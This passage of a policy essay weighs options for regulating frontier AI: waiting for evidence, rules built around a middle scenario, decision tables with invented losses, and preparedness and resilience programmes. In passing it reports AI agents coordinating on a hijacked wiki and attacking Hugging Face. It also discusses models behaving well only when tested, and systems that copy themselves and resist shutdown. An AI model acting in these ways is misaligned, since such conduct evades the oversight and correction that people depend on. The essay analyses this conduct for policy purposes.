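Some opponents of regulation thought even this went too far. In May, *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) had objected to auditing schemes of this kind. The auditors would need legal powers to see inside companies, so the system would still depend on the state. They would also take money from the companies they judged, as credit-rating agencies do. Stout would rather target dangerous capabilities directly, for instance by checking the identity of customers who want access to the most sensitive ones. This is suited to preventing misuse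 by outsiders, but it does little about a company's own agents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball expected companies to make more and more of their most consequential decisions before any public release.

In 2025 Ball rated the chance of a model going rogue as quite low, but by September 2026 he was warning about loss of control. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told an audience in October 2026 that he expected governments to build much of frontier AI policy "in a state of crisis".

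Ball's record partly supports delay, since he waited, saw new evidence and revised his view. He could also say in 2025 that there had not yet been a catastrophe that SB 1047 would have prevented. But the confused response he criticised in June 2026 came from a government that had spent the previous year playing down the danger. A government that waits without preparing may end up legislating in a panic, when mistakes that are hard to undo seem most likely.

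### Past rules that went wrong

Supporters of delay also appeal to history, and three of their cases are worth examining in detail.

In the late 1980s record companies feared that digital audio tape, which makes near-perfect copies, would destroy music sales. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital recorders to block copies of copies and imposed a royalty on recorders and blank media. Digital tape never became popular. Mass copying arrived at the end of the 1990s through personal computers and file-sharing services such as Napster. The Act did little to restrain this copying because it did not treat ordinary computers as recorders. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either.

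The record companies correctly predicted the harm but were wrong about which device would cause it. This is a good reason to be slow to write technical definitions into law. It is weaker evidence that early rules do great damage, because the Act's narrow wording left companies free to develop MP3 players.

In the 1950s, promoters of nuclear power promised electricity "too cheap to meter", while opponents later warned of disastrous accidents. American regulators tightened their requirements during the 1970s, and again after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Construction costs rose several times over, and utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors. Coal plants generated much of the power instead, and coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mainly through air pollution.

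Regulation was only one cause of the decline. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made reactors expensive to finance. The rules probably also contributed to nuclear power's safety record. The history is also a problem for supporters of delay, because the US had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s and the industry grew quickly under those early rules. Much of the expensive tightening came later, some of it in reaction to an accident. The case is therefore a warning about excessive regulation, including rules that governments adopt in alarm, more than about early regulation.

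Dickinson and Frazier cite California's furniture flammability rule. From 1975 the state required the foam in upholstered furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds, to reduce deaths from house fires. Manufacturers complied by adding flame-retardant chemicals, and the rule effectively became a national standard. Researchers later found the chemicals in household dust and in people's blood, and linked some of them to hormonal and developmental harm. They also doubted that treated foam gave much protection, because furniture fires usually start in the fabric. In 2013 California replaced the test with one that manufacturers can pass without the chemicals.

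This is the best of the three examples of a sticky rule, since a doubtful standard lasted almost forty years. But house fires were a familiar danger in 1975, and waiting would not have revealed the side effects of a remedy that few manufacturers were using, though a compulsory review after ten years might have. Dickinson and Frazier recommend reviews and expiry dates for any AI statute that legislators insist on passing, but they doubt that politicians will adopt them. The case also includes the opposite mistake, because companies put the chemicals into millions of homes before anyone had shown that they were safe.

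### When waiting is the irreversible choice

The real-options argument favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which may not be delay. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used similar reasoning to explain why governments should hesitate to let developers permanently destroy a natural area. The development was irreversible, so restricting it kept the options open. In the invented example above, waiting is worth nothing if a year's delay loses the whole $10 billion saving. Economists have formal models for weighing a law against a harm when both would be hard to reverse.

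Wiblin put a practical version of this objection to Ball. Agencies take time to build, so a government that waits until it can see a danger clearly may act too late. If it starts early, it can test and correct its rules while the stakes are lower. He also doubted that AI would ever stop changing long enough for legislators to understand it clearly. Ball replied that democratic governments are supposed to react to what citizens want, and should act in advance only against well-defined threats. His example was the danger that quantum computers would break existing encryption, for which engineers already knew what kind of solution to build.

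Waiting for evidence is reasonable for harms that arrive gradually, but much less reassuring if time is short. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027, and he rejects any plan that assumes more time than that. He also rejects plans that would fail if superintelligence took longer to arrive. Someone who takes both warnings seriously would want safeguards soon, and would want them to remain tolerable for years.

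### Rules that produce evidence

Waiting helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime, and AI companies control much of the evidence that matters. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast in the past year as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with coding. But according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

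Companies may also keep quiet about accidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public, so legislators waiting for signs of trouble during that time would have missed this one.

Dickinson and Frazier expect lawsuits to bring such facts to light. Litigation reveals failures that no legislator would have foreseen, but only when a victim knows whom to sue. Requirements to report incidents, publish safety plans and give outside testers access would provide information sooner. They fit a real options approach well because they are usually easier to reverse than limits on development, and they better inform the later decision.

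Some supporters of delay already accept part of this. Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention for existential risk, a view that is hard to act on unless companies allow inspection. Frazier, who had urged patience in 2025, later joined Ball in proposing a voluntary scheme for testing new models, which they discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026). *Radical Optionality* goes further and combines short-term restraint with building up the government's capacity to regulate.

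Dickinson and Frazier warn that collecting disclosures is useless if an agency lacks the experts to assess them. They cite the environmental impact statements that American law requires for many federal projects. Each statement can cost $250,000 to $2 million, and there is little information on whether they are worth it. Strict limits on release can also reduce what anyone learns. Ball argues that Anthropic could have improved Fable's safeguards by watching how large numbers of people used it, but lost that chance when the government withdrew the model.

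Legislators would also need to know what evidence should end the wait. Neither Rinehart nor Dickinson and Frazier name a test result or an incident that would be enough. A single model, o1, was enough for Ball, but another sceptic could look at the same model and ask for more time.

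## Building rules around the middle scenario

Some legislators do not want to halt AI development but see little sense in waiting for a signal that nobody has defined. They can write rules now for a middle scenario of serious but recoverable harm. These rules might require outside testing and prompt accident reports, and might let officials block a dangerous model without stopping development in general.

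Few writers defend the whole case for building rules around the middle scenario, even though it sounds like common sense. People who recommend a middle course on AI often mean quite different things.

### Four meanings of "middle"

Some people favor building rules around the middle scenario because they think it is the most likely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and to bring harms such as lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power. They presented this as the median outcome but gave it no probability. Even if they are right, it can make sense to prepare for a less likely future, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

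Other people argue for planning around the middle scenario because rules make the most difference there. New rules are unnecessary if AI's harms will be mild, and they won't help if AI will escape human control whatever governments do. Legislators should therefore concentrate on the futures they can change. This is the best argument for planning around the middle scenario, and it can work even if that scenario isn't the most likely.

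A middle course can also be a political compromise between people who fear extinction and people who fear overregulation. It may be all that a parliament can pass, but its popularity is not evidence that it would reduce harm.

Finally, the rules may be moderately strict, tougher than a duty to publish safety plans but looser than a ban on unlicensed development. How strict a rule seems depends on who is judging it. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected Anthropic's proposal for compulsory testing to bring accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. Someone who wants to halt AI development would find the same proposal much too weak.

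A person can consistently hold some of these views and reject the others. Someone who thinks the middle scenario is most likely may still want strict rules because of a small chance of something worse. Someone who thinks rules matter most in the middle scenario may also want them to be strict there.

### Where rules make the most difference

Spelled out, the marginal-difference argument has four premises:

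1. In a mild scenario, existing law copes, so new rules bring little benefit and some cost.
2. In an extreme scenario, no rule that governments could realistically adopt would change the outcome much.
3. In a middle scenario, good rules would avert much of the harm.
4. The middle scenario is likely enough for that benefit to outweigh what the same rules cost in the other scenarios.

If all four are true, a government should judge rules mainly by how they perform in the middle scenario. A rule's expected benefit is the sum over all scenarios of p(s) × [L(no rule, s) − L(a, s)], where p(s) is the probability of scenario s and L(a, s) is the loss under rule a in that scenario. A scenario with a 20% chance where the rule halves the harm can therefore add much more to the sum than a scenario with a 60% chance where the rule changes nothing.

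The fullest statement of this reasoning is *Different senses of alignment by default*, an anonymous post that has to be judged on its argument alone. It sorts opinions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, into five steps, from a guarantee that alignment will happen to a near certainty that it will not. The post calls the worlds where human choices change the outcome most "affectable worlds". It places them near the middle of the range, where developers will fail without a special effort but can succeed with one. It puts the chance that we are in such a world at a little under 50%, but would still let that scenario guide most policy.

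Similar ideas appeared earlier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios according to how hard AI safety turns out to be. Holden Karnofsky, who has long funded and written about AI safety, argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing. But he thought extra effort was most valuable because events could go many different ways.

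Extra safety work should help most when the odds of avoiding catastrophe are about even. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve that rises with the amount of safety work and falls with the difficulty of the problem. The slope of that curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. A little extra work then does about 25 times as much good at even odds as when the outcome is nearly settled. Nobody has measured the real curve, but the general point doesn't depend on its exact shape.

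All these writers, however, are discussing a middle level of difficulty rather than harm. In the anonymous post's middle case, AI escapes control if nobody makes a special effort. That outcome is preventable, but the harm would be extreme. The reasoning supports rules for recoverable harm only if the worst harms are also the ones that rules cannot prevent, which is not generally true. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, while spam, a minor nuisance, persists despite laws against it.

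The post's recommendations also differ from moderate regulation. Its author wants substantial funding for safety research, active regulation of frontier development, and liability reform. He or she thinks moderate rules would be enough only if alignment were easier.

### Amodei's aircraft analogy

The best-known defence of something like middle rules is Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. Laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so the company supported transparency laws in 2025. Then its Claude Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure, and Amodei decided it was time for binding rules.

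He compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or run them badly. He proposed a regulator similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block deployment of a model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents.

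Amodei deliberately stopped there because he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He thought AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures. He proposed laying the groundwork for a faster response.

Amodei's case for moderately strict rules was that officials could not target rules well at an extreme danger until they had seen what form it would take. It did not rest on the marginal-difference argument, because he did not think rules would be powerless against such a danger. In effect, he accepted the argument for waiting but applied it separately to each new level of risk.

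The weakness of this approach is that the levels can change faster than the law. By September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wanted to slow the frontier down. No legislature could have passed and enforced his June proposal by then. Its blocking power was also limited to deployment, so it might not have stopped agents that escaped from a company's own experiments. His November proposal closed that gap by covering companies' internal use.

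### The missing quadrant

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out a view that is easily mistaken for a midpoint between the camps. The essay, which announces the non-profit research organisation STABL, charts opinions about AI on two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the inertia of large organisations.

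In their view, many AI chief executives believe in the technology's power but overlook the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's harshest critics do the same, and concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. People who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and expect the technology to fit around them, are in the opposite corner of the chart.

Kapoor and his co-authors place themselves high on both axes. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of social change will depend more on people and organisations. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and his co-authors also want to ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could make testing faster.

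Their view resembles the case for rules built for intermediate risk, because they expect large effects that institutions can still shape. But they do not choose a scenario of medium severity or recommend moderately strict rules as such, and some of their reforms would probably loosen existing rules. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, centred on resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm. They value slowing change when it gives society time to adapt, but not to keep everything as it is.

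They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that frontier AI agents had produced. This is useful evidence of whether AI can do open-ended research alone, but weaker evidence of how much it can speed up human researchers. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help with coding.

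Bottlenecks that slow AI adoption protect society from some harms better than others. If a hospital adopts AI slowly, harm from the AI's mistakes will also arrive slowly. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before anyone had adopted them, so slow adoption is a poor reason for relaxed rules inside AI companies.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a government must choose among three sets of rules. Light rules rely on existing law and published safety plans. Middle rules add mandatory outside testing, incident reports and a power to block dangerous models. Strict rules forbid new frontier development until the developer proves it is safe. The losses in the table are invented, and they include both the harm AI does and the benefits society gives up by restricting it.

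| Rules | Mild scenario (40%) | Middle scenario (50%) | Extreme scenario (10%) | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 40 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Middle | 5 | 10 | 85 | 15.5 | 85 | 25 |
| Strict | 30 | 25 | 60 | 30.5 | 60 | 30 |

The expected loss is the sum of each scenario's loss times its probability. For middle rules this is 0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 85, or 15.5, about half the figure for either alternative. Strict rules do worse than middle rules even in the middle scenario, because they delay useful AI, including tools that help defenders.

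A government that follows maximin looks only at the worst loss in each row, and so prefers strict rules.

The last column is for minimax regret, a decision rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Regret is the difference between the loss a government suffers and the smallest loss possible in the same scenario. Under middle rules, regret is 5 in the mild scenario, because light rules would have led to no loss. It is 0 in the middle scenario and 25 in the extreme one, where strict rules would have reduced the loss from 85 to 60. Minimax regret favours middle rules because their largest regret, 25, is smaller than that of light rules (40) or strict rules (30).

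Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the column of expected losses. They argue that probabilities for AI risk have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably measure each policy's consequences either, and sometimes nobody can even tell whether they are good or bad.

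The ranking in the example holds under large changes in the odds, which answers part of this objection. Strict rules have a lower expected loss than middle rules only if the extreme scenario is more than about 44% likely, and light rules do only if the mild scenario is more than about 85% likely. Both figures assume that the other two scenarios keep their chances relative to each other. People who disagree strongly about the odds could therefore still agree on middle rules.

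Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but adding a policy to the list can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone adds a total halt, with losses of 60, 50 and 40. Few people would choose it, since its expected loss is 53 and its largest regret is 60. But it lowers the best available loss in the extreme scenario to 40, which raises the largest regret of middle rules to 45. The largest regret of strict rules stays at 30, so strict rules now rank first. This is a flaw, because a government's choice between middle and strict rules should hardly depend on whether someone has proposed a third policy that it will reject.

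### What strict rules would have to achieve

The size of the losses matters more than the odds. Strict rules result in 25 more units of loss than middle rules in the mild scenario and 15 more in the middle one. Weighted by the probabilities of those scenarios, the extra losses total 17.5 units. Because the extreme scenario has a 10% chance, strict rules have the lower expected loss only if they avert over 175 more units than middle rules in that scenario, but in the table they avert only 25 more.

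But the table makes the extreme scenario only two and a half times as bad as an unregulated middle scenario, which is far too little if the extreme scenario is human extinction. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 units and the other losses stay the same. Strict rules then have the lower expected loss if, in a world heading for extinction, they reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1.75 percentage points more than middle rules do. Minimax regret favors strict rules at a lower threshold, once they avert over 30 units more than middle rules do, which is equivalent to 0.3 percentage points.

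The case for middle rules therefore holds only if rules are almost completely powerless in an extreme scenario. If strict rules succeed there even one time in twenty, while middle rules always fail, the strict rules are easily worth their extra cost in this example.

A defender of middle rules can reply that strict rules might achieve nothing extra, or make matters worse. A national halt might let a less careful developer abroad take the lead, and a worldwide one might create a dangerously powerful authority. If so, strict rules would be the worse choice in all three scenarios, however bad extinction is. The AI Futures Project estimates that a strict cap on research computing would gain only about a year, which also suggests that one country's rules have limited power.

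The disagreement is thus about what strict rules could achieve, which depends on enforcement, foreign governments and the difficulty of alignment. Calling the middle scenario more realistic does not help resolve the disagreement.

### Why splitting the difference can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the opposing camps of AI experts is unlikely to work. Some measures, such as transparency, help in any future, so the camps have little to bargain over. Other measures reduce one danger by increasing another.

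Their main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. If superintelligent AI might escape control, these limits help because governments can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. But if AI is a more ordinary technology, the same limits concentrate wealth and power. They also leave many products dependent on the same few models, so an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them. Encouraging open models spreads power and helps defenders, but it would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain.

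A halfway measure can combine the faults of light and strict rules. For example, a partial ban might keep open models from most defenders but not from determined attackers. In the units of the earlier example, it might lose 20 in the mild scenario, 45 in the middle one and 95 in the extreme one. Its expected loss would be 40, which is higher than under either light or strict rules.

This is a convincing objection to choosing a policy because it lies between two camps. It is much weaker against the marginal-difference argument, which compares rules by their results. Narayanan and Kapoor also list many measures they think would help whatever happens, including early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. Most of these would fit in a set of rules built for the middle scenario.

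The power to block a model is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Amodei's version of the power is narrow, since it covers four named dangers and applies only to models above a threshold that most small developers would not reach. But it still gives officials the kind of central control that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

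Their objection was stronger in 2025. Of the risks they discussed, they then considered the most speculative by far to be catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong aims with disastrous results. They expected a badly behaved system to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The attack on Hugging Face makes a duty to test models much harder to dismiss as a response to speculation.

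### Whether weaker rules can prevent extinction

People who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence agree that moderate rules can do little to prevent extinction, but conclude that governments need much stronger ones. A test can reveal that a model is dangerous without making it safe. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a capable enough model might behave well only during tests. A company that must publish and follow a safety plan may write one that commits it to nothing.

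Moderate rules also compete with strong ones for attention. Campaigners have limited time, and legislators who have just passed an AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem.

Many supporters of a ban also welcome weaker laws, partly for practical reasons. A government cannot enforce a ban unless it knows who has enough chips to train a dangerous model. Incident reports and whistleblowers may expose a near miss that persuades politicians to act. Testing has at least a small chance of catching a serious fault, and export controls may ease the pressure to race.

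It is uncertain whether modest laws lead to stronger ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of several gases that destroy the ozone layer, and within five years members had agreed to phase them out. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave regulators weak powers over chemicals already on the market, and Congress did not substantially strengthen it until 2016. In AI, several American states passed transparency laws before Amodei called for binding federal rules, but he attributes his change of mind to Mythos's abilities, not to those laws. Psychological research is also mixed on whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to grant a large one.

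Weak rules can do harm if they bind the wrong company. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a game between a general developer, which builds an AI system, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. In one of the paper's examples, a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers investment in safety, probably because the developer leaves the work to the specialist, which must reach the minimum anyway. The result is theoretical, and real companies also care about their reputations and the risk of lawsuits, but it suggests that a few duties on hospitals and banks may not be better than none. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem because it regulates the developer.

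Someone confident that extinction is close and that a ban would work will see rules for intermediate risk as a first step at best. The case for these rules is stronger if a ban is not currently achievable and campaigning for them takes little effort away from campaigning for a ban. A legislator who already has a moderate bill to vote on may not be giving up a stronger one by supporting it.

### When outcomes cluster at the extremes

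Planning for the median future makes little sense if moderate outcomes are unlikely. Suppose the mild and extreme scenarios each have a 45% chance and the middle scenario has 10%. The median outcome by severity then falls in the middle scenario, even though that scenario is the least likely. A government that planned only for the median would probably be preparing for the wrong scenario.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* draws a related distinction, though its subject is whether a civilisation that survives goes on to flourish. In a "middling" case, out of millions of civilisations like ours, many flourish and many do not, perhaps because fairly small events decide each one's outcome. In a "polarised" case, either nearly all of them flourish or almost none do, and we do not know which. We might put our chance of flourishing at 50% in both cases, but effort can change much more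 in the middling case because the outcome in the polarised case is almost fixed.

If alignment is either easy or practically impossible, the control of AI could be polarised in the same way, and the middle scenario would not be the most likely. The marginal-difference argument, that people should work on the futures they can change, would partly hold even if those futures were rare. But the expected benefit of that work would shrink with their probability.

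With odds of 45%, 10% and 45% for the mild, middle and extreme scenarios, the losses in the earlier table give an expected loss of 49 for light rules, 41.5 for middle rules and 43 for strict rules. Middle rules are narrowly the best choice, but now because they are a tolerable hedge against two very different futures. If the odds of the extreme scenario rise to 50% and those of the mild one fall to 40%, strict rules have a lower expected loss than middle rules, 44.5 compared with 45.5.

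There is some reason to expect AI outcomes to cluster somewhat at the extremes. A system that can copy itself and resist shutdown might keep gaining power until nobody can stop it, while operators can switch off a system that lacks those abilities. Most crises are less extreme because people respond more forcefully as the damage grows. How far AI follows this pattern depends on whether the damage grows slowly enough for people to respond.

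### Where the danger peaks

The mild, middle and extreme scenarios may also be stages that follow one another. In that case, the key quantity is the amount developers have to spend on safety at each level of AI capability to avoid disaster, which AI safety researchers sometimes call the safety tax.

The potential harm from AI plausibly rises and then falls as systems become more capable. AI systems about as capable as people have limited ways to cause an irreversible catastrophe. One that tried to take over would struggle to assemble enough computing power for a secret research laboratory, or to manipulate its developer while staff were watching for signs of manipulation. Moderately more capable systems could do far more damage. They may also arrive when AI has automated much of capabilities research but less of safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

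For much more capable systems, the burden of keeping them safe might fall again. By then, researchers with AI assistants might have discovered designs that are safe without constant supervision. Better evidence of the dangers could also make it easier for companies and governments to agree on precautions.

The rise in risk is more plausible than the later fall. Researchers would have to survive the dangerous period to benefit from safer designs, and they could not fully trust safety research done by AI assistants whose own aims were in doubt. A new kind of AI might also make earlier safety methods obsolete.

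If the danger peaks at moderately superhuman AI, rules for recoverable harm could suit current systems but soon become inadequate. A test that catches an agent breaking into a website may not catch one that understands the test and hides its intentions. Strict rules, however, would impose their full cost now, when the necessary spending on safety may still be fairly low. This is a better reason to start with rules for the middle scenario than the claim that nothing can be done about an extreme one. But governments would then have to tighten the rules before the peak, and a government that has settled on the middle scenario may neglect to do so.

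Another version of the anonymous post on alignment, *Senses of Alignment By Default*, recommends a portfolio for this reason. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected that version under a rule against text written with a language model's help. Most effort would go to measures that matter in the middle of the post's range, and a smaller share to preparations for worse cases, such as monitoring computing power and building the machinery for international cooperation. The post also recommends measures that do little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

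In the earlier example, such preparations might raise the losses under middle rules to 7 in the mild scenario and 12 in the middle one, but lower the loss in the extreme scenario from 85 to 70. At the original odds, the expected loss would rise only slightly, from 15.5 to 15.8, while the largest regret would fall from 25 to 10. That improvement depends on officials recognising an extreme danger in time to use the preparations.

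## Preparing and adapting instead of choosing a scenario

Some writers would make preparation the main policy instead of a supplement to rules built for intermediate risk. They doubt that lawmakers know enough to build rules around any one scenario, so they want governments to invest now in measures that would help in all of them. The idea has two well-developed versions, one focused on making governments ready to regulate and the other on making society better able to withstand harm.

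### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation known as LawAI. In *Radical Optionality*, which they published in April 2026, they advise governments to avoid strict rules for now but to build up the ability to regulate well at short notice. Optionality here means a government's ability to choose among many responses later. They make four assumptions:

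1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such important civilian and military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. It takes years to build institutions that can provide that oversight, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

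The fourth assumption addresses the view that governments should simply wait for evidence. A government without trained staff or good information can do little when a danger appears, much as an oil company with drilling rights but no engineers gains little when the price of oil rises.

Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market by comparing nuclear power with nuclear weapons. Many people think governments regulated nuclear power too heavily, but hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will regulate it whatever free-market writers advise, and an unprepared government is likely to do it harshly and badly. The analogy is limited because AI models have thousands of purposes rather than one, but it does show that a general preference for free markets isn't enough to decide whether AI should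 be left to the market.

Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution. They accept that even a small chance of an infinite loss would outweigh a large finite benefit, but they share the common objections that AI might prevent other catastrophes and that authoritarian states would keep developing it. Since nobody can calculate whether the benefits exceed the risks, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually helped society in the long run. That is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a technology that had ended civilisation.

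They tell readers who want stricter rules to support the proposed measures anyway, arguing that more drastic ones, such as a treaty banning frontier development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face and before Amodei called for a slowdown, so their political forecast is now less certain.

### What governments would buy

Most of the measures in *Radical Optionality* would give officials better information. Companies would publish what they can safely reveal about their models and send more sensitive details to a federal agency. The Biden administration proposed such a reporting rule, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Once reporting worked, independent auditors would check whether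 each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

Employees also need protection if they report dangers when no law has been broken. For example, releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone would probably have been legal. California's SB 53 gives special protection only to staff whose job involves catastrophic risk. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect anyone who tells the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

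Winter and Bullock also propose that agencies and allied governments set up secure ways to share what they learn before an emergency, and that regulators tell companies which safety information they can exchange without breaking antitrust law. They want the US to give its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a permanent legal basis and more money. They also want it to recruit more experts and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in a crisis. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the American centre's funding, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

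They think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such measures. They argue that a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the spending many times over, even if the money were otherwise wasted. A simple calculation supports them at current budgets. To break even, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of helping would need to provide $20 billion in benefits if it succeeded, about 0.02% of the world's annual economic output.

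But this doesn't show that spending should be nearly unlimited. Few people have the skills agencies need, so the tenth billion would probably achieve much less than the first. Political attention is even scarcer. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

They are more willing to risk wasting public money than slowing innovation, because wasted money does limited damage, whereas slower innovation could forfeit AI's benefits and might even increase the danger. Without that difference, their argument might also justify heavy burdens on companies, since a 5% chance of preventing disaster would be worth some lost innovation too. Someone who believes that a slowdown would clearly reduce the danger therefore has no reason to support only public spending.

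### The resilience programme

Narayanan and Kapoor want to improve resilience, and are less concerned with what a government might need to do to AI companies. Resilience combines prevention with response, because people act before an accident to limit the damage afterwards. For example, a backup generator cannot prevent a power cut, but it lets a hospital keep its patients alive until the power returns.

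They sort the measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Expected effect across futures |
|---|---|---|
| General strength of society | A free press, fair labour markets | Helps in all |
| Foundations for technical defences and policy | Research on risks, transparency, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Helps in all |
| Direct defences and warnings | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Helps in all |
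| Spreading access and control | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | Helps if AI is a normal technology, but could make superintelligence harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning a government should be glad it adopted them whatever happens. They prefer such policies to a compromise between the camps. They recommend the fourth group more cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

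Some measures in that group are much easier to reverse than others. A legislature can merge several regulators into one, and a company can withdraw a defensive tool that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied its weights. A government that wants to be able to change course should therefore be more careful about open releases of the most capable models than about the other measures. Open models still have the advantage that outside researchers can study them.

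By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks. Infrastructure is one area that already needs it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against the risks. A water company that can still run its pumps by hand is better off whether the AI fails by accident, under attack or because it has escaped human control, though in the last case manual pumps might only delay the harm.

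### Robust decision-making

Both programmes informally follow the logic of robust decision-making, a method that analysts at RAND, an American research institute, developed for problems in which prediction fails. Analysts start with a proposed policy and run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions. They identify the conditions in which the policy fails, change it to cope with more of them, and test it again. They want a policy that performs acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them, whereas a conventional planner predicts the most likely future and looks for the best policy in it.

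*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures and counted it as failing when costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in nearly 120 of them, mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of the rain soaked into underground reserves, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

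The analysts then kept the plan's first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. This reduced the number of failures to about 30, and adding some early investment in recycling and water storage reduced it to 25. Most of the improvement came from monitoring and adjusting, although the simulations assumed that the agency would adjust when it needed to. Rainfall patterns change slowly enough for a check every five years, but an AI regulator would need to check far more often.

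The method can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the scheme in 2007, two government bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without the scheme Congress would pay uninsured victims nothing. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the scheme saved money under almost any other assumption about those payments. Congress renewed it. In the invented example of light, middle and strict rules, the decisive assumption was how much strict rules could achieve in an extreme scenario.

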